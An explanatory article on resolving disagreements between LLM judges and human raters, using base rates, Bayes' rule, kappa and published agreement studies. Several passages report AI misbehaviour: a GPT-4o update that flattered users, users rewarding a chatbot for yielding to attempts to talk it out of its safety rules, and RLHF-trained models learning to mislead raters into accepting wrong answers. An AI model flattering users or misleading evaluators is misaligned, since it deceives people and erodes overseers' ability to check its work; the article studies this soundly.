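# When an LLM Judge and Human Ratings Disagree: Judge Error or Rater Error?

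## What counts as a disagreement between an LLM judge and a rater?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score or label another model's answers. Developers rely on such judges because chatbots produce far more answers than people could read. Human raters still evaluate some of these answers. They include users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, crowd workers who are paid to fill in rating forms, and experts who grade answers using their knowledge of the subject. A judge and a rater sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same answer, and the most interesting case is when the rater approves of an answer that the judge scores as wrong. The judge may be at fault, but it is just as possible that the rater did not check the answer or cared about something other than correctness.

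### How a judge reaches a verdict

A developer sends the judge model a prompt containing the user's question, the answer to grade and some instructions, then reads the verdict from the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template, in which the judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a single integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Because one score covers all three qualities, a 4 might mean a false answer or a true answer that rambles. Someone also has to pick the score below which an answer counts as incorrect, and a different cut-off produces different disagreements. Picking a sensible cut-off takes some knowledge of the judge's calibration, which is how closely its stated score or confidence matches how often it is right.

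In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both, along with a variant that gives the judge a reference answer, normally a verified one. The reference matters most where the judge is weak in the subject. In a test on maths questions, Zheng and colleagues counted 14 grading failures in 20 with the default prompt and 3 in 20 with a reference, even though the reference was only the judge's own solution, written before it saw the answers. GPT-4 could misgrade even elementary problems that it was able to solve alone, because the answers it was grading misled it.

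Many judge prompts also include a rubric, a list of what a good answer must do. Some developers have the judge return a yes or no for each criterion instead of one overall judgment, as *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a separate judge for each quality, but *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting up the criteria did worse than using a single rubric. The study tested five designs of pointwise grader, with five models, on four benchmarks that experts had already graded, and the plain single-rubric design came closest to the experts. For open-ended written answers, that measured result deserves more weight than a rule of thumb. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge reply "Unknown" when it lacks information, which leaves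 some answers with no verdict to disagree with.

### Where human ratings come from

Anthropic calls user feedback sparse and self-selected, and adds that users rarely explain what went wrong. Some feedback is implicit in the user's next chat message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found that complaints were common in later turns and praise was rare.

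Other users vote on LMArena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena, where they put a question to two unnamed models and choose A, B, a tie or "both bad". In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes from 2025. Over a thousand of the prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". Users still picked a winner for 79% of these, and it is hard to see what they were judging.

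Crowd workers are paid to rate answers according to written instructions, and they usually have no special knowledge of the subject. Experts are supposed to have that knowledge. Dev and colleagues treat expert graders as the gold standard, and in several of their tests the single-rubric judge matched or beat non-experts. But researchers use the word "expert" loosely. Zheng and colleagues' 58 "expert-level" labellers were mostly graduate students, and they rated answers to questions ranging from role-play to mathematics.

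### Correct, or merely welcome

An endorsement is any favourable human rating, such as a thumbs-up, a winning vote or the label "correct". Only the label is a judgment about truth. A rater can vote for the less wrong of two wrong answers, and a thumbs-up can mean little more than that the user liked the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that led GPT-4o to flatter and validate its users. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training as a reward signal, and it thinks such feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. Liu and colleagues found a cruder example in chat logs, where users praised a chatbot for going along with improper requests, including attempts to talk it out of its safety rules.

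Complaints are ambiguous too. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer to the original request. They had a model classify real negative feedback by whether it should apply to every future user who asks the same question, and only 47.9% met that standard. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and found 86.1% of them correct.

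Raters can miss errors even when asked directly about correctness. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a trial in the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Thirty-eight students rated GPT-4o's feedback on their solutions for usefulness and apparent correctness, each on a five-point scale. The averages were 3.6 for usefulness and 4.4 for correctness, so the students distinguished between the two. Yet 13 of the 64 pieces of feedback contained errors. On the problem with the most ratings, students gave sound feedback an average of 4.3 for correctness and faulty feedback 4.0. This difference, based on 27 ratings of sound feedback and 9 of faulty feedback, could not be distinguished from chance.

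An LLM judge and a rater can disagree only if they answered the same question. If a judge marks an answer false and a user found it pleasant, they have not contradicted each other. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) separates preference data, which it uses to check whether the judge picks the same winner as the reference judgment, from correctness data, where the label records whether the final answer is right.

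### The four combinations

Once a judge and a rater have each labelled an answer correct or incorrect, it falls into one of four cells.

| | Rater: correct | Rater: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | Both accept. Usually a good answer, sometimes an error that fooled both | Judge alone accepts. The judge missed an error, or the rater turned down a good answer |
| **Judge: incorrect** | Flagged case. The judge turned down a good answer, or the rater endorsed a bad one | Both reject. Usually a bad answer, sometimes a good one that both misread |

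A flagged case is an answer that a rater endorses and the judge scores as incorrect. It can result from a judge false negative, where the judge marks a correct answer incorrect, or a rater false positive, where a rater endorses an incorrect answer. Some flagged cases involve no error because more than one rating is reasonable, which is called rating indeterminacy. Telling these possibilities apart requires adjudication, in which someone independent of both the judge and the rater checks the case again.

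The two cells where judge and rater agree deserve some suspicion as well, because a fluent wrong answer can fool both. Such answers break the assumption of conditional independence, which is that judge and rater err independently given whether an answer is correct. Under that assumption, shared errors would be fairly rare as long as each side is usually right. Zheng and colleagues saw judges repeat the mistake in the answer they were grading, and the physics students mostly missed the errors in front of them. When such a judge is paired with such a rater, a false answer ends up among the agreed successes. The agreed failures can also contain good answers, for instance when the reference answer is mistaken and both sides relied on it. Reviewing only the disagreements will never find these cases.

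### The table in numbers

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests question answering on South Korean fire-safety law. Its 876 real questions came from a government petition portal, and the reference answers were the National Fire Agency's official replies. GPT-4o was both the model under test and the judge. The prompt told the judge to output only 1 if an answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official reply, and only 0 otherwise. To check the judge, two of the paper's authors rated GPT-4o's answers with access to the official replies and the relevant legal documents.

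| Share of answers | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Judge and raters agree on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. Some of that would happen by luck, because both sides accept most answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two labellers, corrects for this:

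κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge marked 62.1% of the answers "correct" at random and the raters marked 72.0% "correct" at random, both would accept 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the answers and both would reject 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, so they would agree on 55.3% by chance. With the observed agreement of 88.3%, kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

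The disagreements, which cover 11.7% of the answers, run mostly in one direction. Flagged cases account for 10.8 of those 11.7 percentage points, or 92%. Most of the disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. One labeller accepts 62.1% of the answers and the other accepts 72.0%, so they must disagree on at least 9.9% of them.

The reason the judge was stricter is less clear. The prompt required answers to be comprehensive as well as true, and Chae and colleagues suggest that the judge may reject an answer that fits the facts but is underspecified, where a person would accept it. Elsewhere they give nearly the opposite explanation, that the judge rejects answers with more detail than a terse official reply. Their example of an answer that only the raters accepted fits this second explanation. Someone had asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp that is open to the outside air can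 go without fire detectors. The agency replied that an exemption for places with outside airflow, such as barns, might apply, and told the questioner to settle the details with the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place, including places with outside airflow but also bathrooms and press factories. It is not obvious that the raters were right to accept this answer. The example of an answer that only the judge accepted is stranger, because Chae and colleagues defend the answer and criticise the judge for failing to recognise it as correct, although the judge had accepted it.

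If we treat the raters' labels as the truth, we can calculate three more quantities from the table. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a judge or rater accepts, here 61.2 / 72.0 = 85.0% for the judge. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that a judge or rater rejects, here 27.1 / 28.0 = 96.8% for the judge. The base rate is the share of all answers that are correct, here 72.0%. Under this assumption, every flagged case is a judge false negative, which is what the paper calls it.

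### Why human labels became the yardstick

The practice of judging LLM judges by how often they agree with people owes much to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The researchers had six models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected around 3,000 human votes on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

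Those votes were preferences that combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one choice. For preferences, human judgment is a hard standard to dispute, since the aim is to predict what people like. But people can be wrong about fire regulations, and the four percentages in the statute table are not enough by themselves to show whether to trust the raters or the judge. If the judge's labels are treated as the truth instead, the same table gives the raters a sensitivity of 98.6% and a specificity of 71.5%, which means they accept more than a quarter of the wrong answers, and every flagged case becomes a rater false positive. Kappa is 0.74 whichever set of labels is treated as the truth.

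The evidence supporting the raters in that study comes from outside the table. Both raters had the legal documents in front of them, and Chae and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 between them. If each accepted about 72% of the answers, they differed on roughly one answer in twenty, so isolated mistakes by one rater are unlikely to explain most of the 10.8%. However, the kappa would not reveal a misreading that both raters shared.

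## What does one disagreement say about who is wrong?

When the judge and the rater disagree about an answer that is simply correct or incorrect, one of them has made a mistake. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each makes that kind of mistake and, often more strongly, on what share of all the answers are correct.

### The odds that the judge is wrong

The two possible mistakes have these probabilities:

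correct answer, flagged = base rate × rater sensitivity × (1 − judge sensitivity)

incorrect answer, flagged = (1 − base rate) × (1 − rater specificity) × judge specificity

Multiplying the rates like this assumes conditional independence. Dividing the upper line by the lower gives the odds that the judge is wrong. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

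Suppose that raters accept 90% of correct answers and reject 60% of incorrect ones, while the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 85% of incorrect ones. If half of all answers are correct, the two lines come to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.17. The odds are 0.045 / 0.17 = 0.26, so the judge is wrong in about 21% of flagged cases. Now keep the same judge and the same raters, and change only the base rate:

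| Base rate | Judge wrong, per 10,000 answers | Rater wrong, per 10,000 answers | Share of flagged cases where the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 1,700 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 720 | 680 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 855 | 170 | 83% |

As a model improves, it gives more correct answers that the judge can wrongly reject and fewer incorrect answers that raters can wrongly endorse. With these error rates, judge errors outnumber rater errors among flagged cases once the base rate of correct answers passes about 0.79. A team may have checked its flagged cases last year, found mostly careless users and ignored such cases since. If its model has improved, it could now be discarding mostly judge errors, even though the judge and the users haven't changed.

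The same arithmetic applies to software that detects AI-written essays. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), AI wrote about 16% of the essays a detector flags in one population and 95% of those the same detector flags in another, only because AI-written essays are more common in the second. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point about LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They assume that a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across datasets while the share of correct answers changes, so the probability that an answer is correct given the judge's verdict must change too.

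At a base rate of 0.8, the odds that an answer is correct start at 4 to 1. The judge rejects 10% of correct answers and 85% of incorrect ones, so its rejection multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.85, lowering them to 0.47, or a 32% chance that the answer is correct. The rater endorses 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, so the endorsement multiplies the odds by 2.25 and raises the chance to 51%. At a base rate of 0.95, the answer still has a 69% chance of being correct after the judge rejects it, so this judge's rejections are wrong more often than right even before we consider the rating.

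### Ten thousand answers

At a base rate of 0.8, the same rates divide 10,000 answers as follows:

| | Both accept | Rater alone accepts (flagged) | Judge alone accepts | Neither accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 6,480 | 720 | 720 | 80 | 8,000 |
| **Incorrect answers** | 120 | 680 | 180 | 1,020 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | 6,600 | 1,400 | 900 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

The 1,400 flagged cases are split almost evenly between judge errors and rater errors. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss the 120 wrong answers that the judge and the raters both accept and the 80 correct answers that they both reject.

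The totals can also mislead. The raters endorse 40% of the wrong answers, yet they accept 8,000 answers, exactly as many as are correct, because their 800 wrongful endorsements happen to cancel their 800 wrongful rejections. The judge accepts 7,500, which understates the model's accuracy by five points. If fewer than 60% of the answers were correct, the same judge would overstate it. Lee and colleagues show the same reversal for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, whose raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

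Counts of judge errors also depend on the base rate. This judge wrongly rejects 800 answers and wrongly accepts 300, so it looks strict, although it is less reliable on incorrect answers than on correct ones. At a base rate of 0.5, it would wrongly reject 500 and wrongly accept 750, and it would look lenient. Published counts show a similar conflict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones when judges compared 624 answers with reference answers, mostly because the references were incomplete. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers. The difference may come partly from the judges and partly from the answers they graded. The formula needs separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers, so neither paper's figures can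 be used in it directly.

### Experts and hurried users

The value of an endorsement depends mostly on how often the rater also endorses wrong answers. With the base rate at 0.8 and every other rate as before, changing the rater's specificity gives:

| Rater | Specificity | Share of flagged cases where the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 0.95 | 89% |
| Rater in the example above | 0.60 | 51% |
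| Hurried user | 0.30 | 38% |
| Rater who endorses 90% of everything | 0.10 | 32% |

The bottom row is 32%, the same as for the judge's rejection alone, because a rater who endorses correct and incorrect answers equally often adds no information. An expert's endorsement is strong evidence, but even that may not be enough when the model performs poorly. At a base rate of 0.5, a rater would have to reject more than 89% of wrong answers before the judge was more likely than the rater to be wrong in a flagged case.

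A specificity of 0.3 is plausible. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers three minutes to check a model's answer about a long text, and experienced programmers ten minutes to check a program, with higher pay for correct verdicts. These raters accepted 30–47% of wrong outputs from the original models. After the models went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly, the raters accepted 48–70% of wrong outputs, while the models' accuracy hardly improved.

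The rater's specificity may not stay fixed as the model improves. Suppose training raises the base rate from 0.5 to 0.8 but also makes the remaining errors more persuasive, so that rater specificity falls from 0.6 to 0.35. The judge's share of the errors in flagged cases then rises from 21% to 39%, so the rater is still more likely to be wrong. If specificity had stayed at 0.6, the judge's share would have risen to 51%.

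All of these percentages depend on knowing the error rates, and as with the fire-safety table, agreements and disagreements alone are not enough to work them out. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give a medical example. Doctors tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic infection. A blood test was positive for 125 of them and a stool examination for only 40, and 87 people were positive on the blood test alone. About 25% of the refugees were infected if the stool examination was right, and about 77% if the blood test was. Outside knowledge favoured the blood test, since specialists put the sensitivity of the stool examination between 7% and 47%. Someone reading a flagged case needs similar knowledge about the judge and the rater, normally from a sample of answers with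 verified labels.

### When judge and rater make the same mistakes

Conditional independence fails when a property of an answer affects both the judge and the rater. In the medical example, a severe infection puts more parasites in the stool, which makes them easier to find. If severity also affects the other test, the two tests tend to miss the same mild cases. For written answers, the shared property might be difficulty or a confident, polished style.

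Suppose half of the 2,000 incorrect answers in the example are plain and half are polished. Raters accept 20% of the plain ones and 60% of the polished ones, while the judge accepts 5% and 25%. Overall, raters accept 40% and the judge 15%, as before. But the number that both accept is now 160 (10 plain and 150 polished), instead of the 120 expected under independence. The flagged cases therefore contain 40 fewer rater errors, and the answers that only the judge accepts contain 40 fewer judge errors.

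The odds change little here. The judge's share of the errors in flagged cases rises from 51% to 53%, even though polish triples the raters' errors and multiplies the judge's by five. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated imperfect medical tests and likewise found that ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias when the hidden trait had a moderate effect. The number of hidden errors changes more, rising by a third.

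Stronger overlap can distort both. Dendukuri and Joseph measure it by the covariance between the two tests, calculated separately for people with and without the disease. For incorrect answers, their formulas become:

both accept = (1 − rater specificity) × (1 − judge specificity) + covariance

rater alone accepts = (1 − rater specificity) × judge specificity − covariance

The covariance cannot exceed the smaller specificity minus the product of the two, which in the example is 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09. For correct answers, the formula uses sensitivities instead, and the maximum is again 0.09. The next table sets the covariance at half its maximum, which is a lot of overlap, and leaves everyone's overall error rates unchanged.

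| Where errors overlap | Flagged cases | Judge wrong in | Wrong answers both accept | Correct answers both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,400 | 51% | 120 | 80 |
| Incorrect answers only | 1,310 | 55% | 210 | 80 |
| Correct answers only | 1,040 | 35% | 120 | 440 |
| Both | 950 | 38% | 210 | 440 |

When the judge and raters make the same errors, they always disagree less often, but the odds that the judge is wrong in a given disagreement can rise or fall. If both accept polished but wrong answers, fewer disagreements come from rater mistakes, and the judge looks worse. But if both misjudge the same unusual but correct answers, fewer disagreements come from judge mistakes, and the judge looks better. A falling disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge has improved. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US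 FDA's guide for makers of medical tests, warns that two tests can agree well and both have poor sensitivity and specificity.

A very lenient judge can also leave many wrong answers without a disagreement, even if its errors are independent of the raters'. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge monitoring a live transaction system that caught roughly one defect pattern in five and, in one batch, flagged nothing. If the judge in the 10,000-answer example rejected only 20% of wrong answers, the number of wrong answers that both sides accept would rise from 120 to 640.

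It is still unclear how much real judges and raters overlap, but they plausibly share a weakness for style. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists a preference for longer responses and deference to authoritative references among the known biases of LLM judges. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed responses when the responses are assertive or verbose.

The evidence is mixed on whether LLMs and humans find the same items difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text labelling of 14 political science papers with 13 LLMs and three human coders, and found that LLMs and humans disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the humans. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and the judge performed much better where the five agreed.

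By contrast, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found little overlap between which of 1,600 news summaries were hard for people to judge and which were hard for 17 small LLM judges. They counted a summary as hard to judge on a quality such as coherence if its ratings were far from those predicted from how good it was overall and how strict the raters were. This difficulty correlated at only 0.145 between people and models, and using only the larger models did not raise the correlation. The models had the most trouble with consistency, where 75% of their ratings fell in the hard half compared with 51% for people, while people had more trouble with coherence.

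These results are compatible, because the political science and conversation studies looked at where labels conflict, while Cong and colleagues looked at erratic scores. None of them measured how often a judge and a rater are wrong about the same answer, which the formulas require. Cong and colleagues' result suggests that this overlap varies with the quality being judged, and that a figure for one task should not be used for another.

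### What else shifts the odds

The judge's confidence can help distinguish flagged cases that otherwise look identical. Suppose its 10% wrongful rejection rate is made up of 3 percentage points of high-confidence rejections and 7 of low-confidence ones, and its 85% rightful rejection rate is made up of 70 and 15. At a base rate of 0.8, the judge is then wrong in 28% of the high-confidence flagged cases and 81% of the low-confidence ones. It is still wrong in 51% of all flagged cases.

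Real confidence scores are useful but less dependable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that returns a verdict with probabilities and no written reasoning. On pairs of answers matched for style, the judge's confidence separated correct verdicts from mistaken ones with an AUROC of 0.84, meaning a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistaken one 84% of the time. On another part of the test, the AUROC was 0.76. On prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge in the study performed near chance but was still confident, so confidence would not help there.

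People's confidence matters as well. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) had an LLM judge and human annotators compare stories for similarity and rate their own certainty from 1 to 5. When the judge rated its certainty 2 or 3, it agreed with the annotators no more often than chance. When the judge rated its certainty 5 and the annotators rated theirs 4 or 5, they agreed on 95–97% of cases. A disagreement where both sides are confident is therefore unusual in such data, and probably a better use of a reviewer's time than one where the judge was guessing.

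How much a second rating changes the odds depends on how independent it is. If another rater with the same error rates independently endorses the answer, the chance that the judge is wrong rises from 51% to 70%, and if that rater rejects it, the chance falls to 15%. If instead a second, independent judge also rejects the answer, the chance falls from 51% to 11%.

But independent second judges are hard to find. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings from one model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings. Using different models helps only somewhat. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas if their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item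 in the whole set. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) attributes this kind of dependence to shared training text, benchmarks and synthetic data, and to training one model on another's outputs. We also can't count on better models to solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

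High confidence does not make a second judge's verdict reliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a verdict-only judge with ordinary LLM judges and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of the verdict-only judge's confident errors.

A second judge related to the first can provide useful evidence when it disagrees, even though its agreement adds little. Suppose it repeats 80% of the first judge's wrongful rejections and 95% of its rightful ones. If it also rejects the answer, the chance that the first judge is wrong falls only from 51% to 47%. If it accepts the answer, that chance rises to 81%.

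The topic matters because a base rate pooled across topics may not match any one of them. If two thirds of the 10,000 answers concern an easy subject with a base rate of 0.95, and one third a hard subject with a base rate of 0.5, the overall base rate is 0.8 and the judge is wrong in 51% of flagged cases, as before. But it is wrong in 83% of the flagged cases on the easy subject and 21% on the hard one. Error rates can vary by topic too. The judges in *SLMJury* wrongly rejected correct answers mainly in mathematics and general reasoning, and in competition mathematics they sometimes did so just because the notation or derivation was unusual. A solution that raters endorsed therefore deserves more credit than the pooled rates would give it when its method is unfamiliar.

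### When the rater rejects and the judge accepts

The reverse case needs its own formula, because the judge is now wrong if the answer is incorrect. The odds that the judge is wrong are:

[(1 − base rate) × rater specificity × (1 − judge specificity)] / [base rate × (1 − rater sensitivity) × judge sensitivity]

In the 10,000-answer example, the odds that the judge is wrong are 180 to 720, so it is wrong in 20% of the cases where it accepts an answer and the human rejects it. At a base rate of 0.5 it is wrong in 50%, and at 0.95 in 5%. This trend is the opposite of the one for flagged cases because, as the model improves, whoever rejected the answer becomes more likely to be wrong.

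With these rates, in the reverse case, where the rater rejects an answer and the judge accepts it, the answer's chance of being correct is 80% both before and after the two verdicts, because they cancel exactly. The exact cancellation is a coincidence of the numbers, but it shows why a rejection shouldn't automatically be taken to mean that someone has found an error.

Here the rater's sensitivity matters more than their specificity. Raising specificity from 0.6 to 0.95, which made a large difference in the flagged cases, moves the judge's share of the errors only from 20% to 28%. Raising sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.98 moves it from 20% to 56%, because a rater who almost never rejects a good answer is more likely to be right when they do reject one. An expert who catches every error but also marks down good answers for their style would therefore be much more reliable when approving an answer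 than when rejecting one.

The example produces 1,400 flagged cases and 900 reverse ones, and the measured data are more lopsided. In the fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues, nearly all the disagreements were flagged cases. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared a judge with the majority label of four annotators on 35 responses. When the two differed, the judge had almost always rejected a response that the majority accepted.

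## How closely do LLM judges match human labels?

To work out whether the judge or the human rater is probably wrong in a flagged case, we need the judge's error rates against verified answers. Most studies of LLM judges instead measure how often the judge gives the same label as a person (agreement), which is easier to obtain. Some also measure whether a judge repeats its verdict when it grades the same answer again (consistency), and a few measure calibration.

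A judge can have one of these properties without the others. A judge that rejects every answer is perfectly consistent but useless. One that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. A judge can also agree with raters because it makes the same mistakes they do.

### Agreement varies widely by task

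*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on rating tasks that people had already done for 20 existing datasets, with over 70,000 items in all. The researchers used the annotators' original instructions as prompts where they could find them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for labels such as yes and no, and with Spearman's correlation for graded scores. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

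GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, 0.50, and shared the highest average kappa, 0.28. But its results on individual datasets were extremely uneven:

| What the judge rated | Kappa, GPT-4o and people | Kappa, one person and the pooled human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (LLMBar-natural) | 0.84 | no estimate |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Dialogue quality (Topical Chat) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
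| Medical safety | 0.01 | no estimate |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On factual consistency, GPT-4o matched the pooled labels about as well as a single person did. The medical safety result is harder to interpret because many models responded with an explanation instead of a rating, and the researchers replaced each invalid response with a random label. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, so part of this result may reflect models not giving ratings. Random labels can't explain the negative kappa in the last row, where GPT-4o disagreed with the raters more often than chance would predict. However, those raters also barely agreed with each other.

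Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model's graded scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts' scores. They speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that LLMs also pick up. If that is right, high agreement with non-experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement with experts. The models also matched people better on human-written text than on text from other models, which LLM judges normally grade.

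All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But newer studies still find that a judge's success depends heavily on the task.

### Can a judge replace a rater?

Agreement figures alone don't show how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. The test compares the LLM with each human annotator in turn, using the remaining annotators as the standard. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled.

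Suppose annotators A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 answers. The test first compares the LLM with A. For each answer, it counts how many of B's and C's labels each one matches. Say the LLM matches more on 18 answers, A matches more on 22, and they tie on 60. A tie counts in favour of both, so the LLM does at least as well as A on 78% of the answers, and A does at least as well as the LLM on 82%.

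The test then subtracts a margin from A's figure, because people cost more than an LLM. Calderon and colleagues set this margin at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If A is an expert, the LLM's 78% has to be significantly higher than 82% − 20% = 62%. A paired t-test checks whether the difference could be luck. Here the t-statistic is:

t = (0.82 − 0.78 − 0.20) / 0.063 = −2.5

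The standard error of the difference between the two figures is 0.063. The p-value is about 0.007, so the LLM wins against A.

The same procedure then sets aside B, then C. Running several tests raises the chance that the LLM wins at least one by luck, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction makes each win harder to get. The LLM passes if it still wins against at least half of the annotators.

The margin can change the result. If A were a crowd worker, the same labels would give t = −0.9 and a p-value of about 0.17, and the LLM would fail. The LLM can therefore pass against experts with labels that would fail against crowd workers, even though the human was slightly closer to the other annotators in both cases. A pass means that the LLM is not much worse than the people it would replace, given what they cost. This standard is sensible for a developer who wants to save money on routine labels,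 but too lenient for someone deciding whether to believe a judge over an expert in a flagged case.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six LLMs. With a plain prompt, almost every model passed the test for restaurant reviews and for the framing of climate articles, but none passed it for MT-Bench or for SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had scored. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass for SummEval. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases.

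Results also differed within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for questions about colour, such as how many colours a lesion had, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A dermatology team that looked only at the combined result could trust the judge on features it judges poorly.

The test can be hard to use because it needs several people to label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require the same annotators to label every item. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks whether the mixed panel's labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human panel's. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

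### High averages and hard items

Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 97% of 900 easy answers and 55% of 100 hard ones. Overall agreement is (873 + 55) / 1,000 = 92.8%, but on the hard answers the judge does little better than chance, and they produce 45 of the 72 disagreements. A reviewer who assumes the judge is about 93% reliable will trust it far too much when reviewing disagreements.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a real version of this problem. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The researchers compared the average human score with the average LLM score using the intraclass correlation. This statistic is close to 1 when scores differ a lot from item to item but hardly at all between the raters of the same item. On a scale from 0 to 5, the pooled figure was 0.853. Separately,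 the benchmarks looked like this:

| Benchmark | Intraclass correlation, people and LLMs | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 8.5% |

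Li and colleagues use the phrase "reliability illusion" for the way good results on clear-cut tasks can make a pooled figure look high. But the last column shows that the LLMs came closest to the human scores on MT-Bench, where the correlation was lowest. This can happen if most MT-Bench answers get similar scores. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 out of 5 will then usually be close to the human score, but it will be bad at finding the few answers that deserve a 2.

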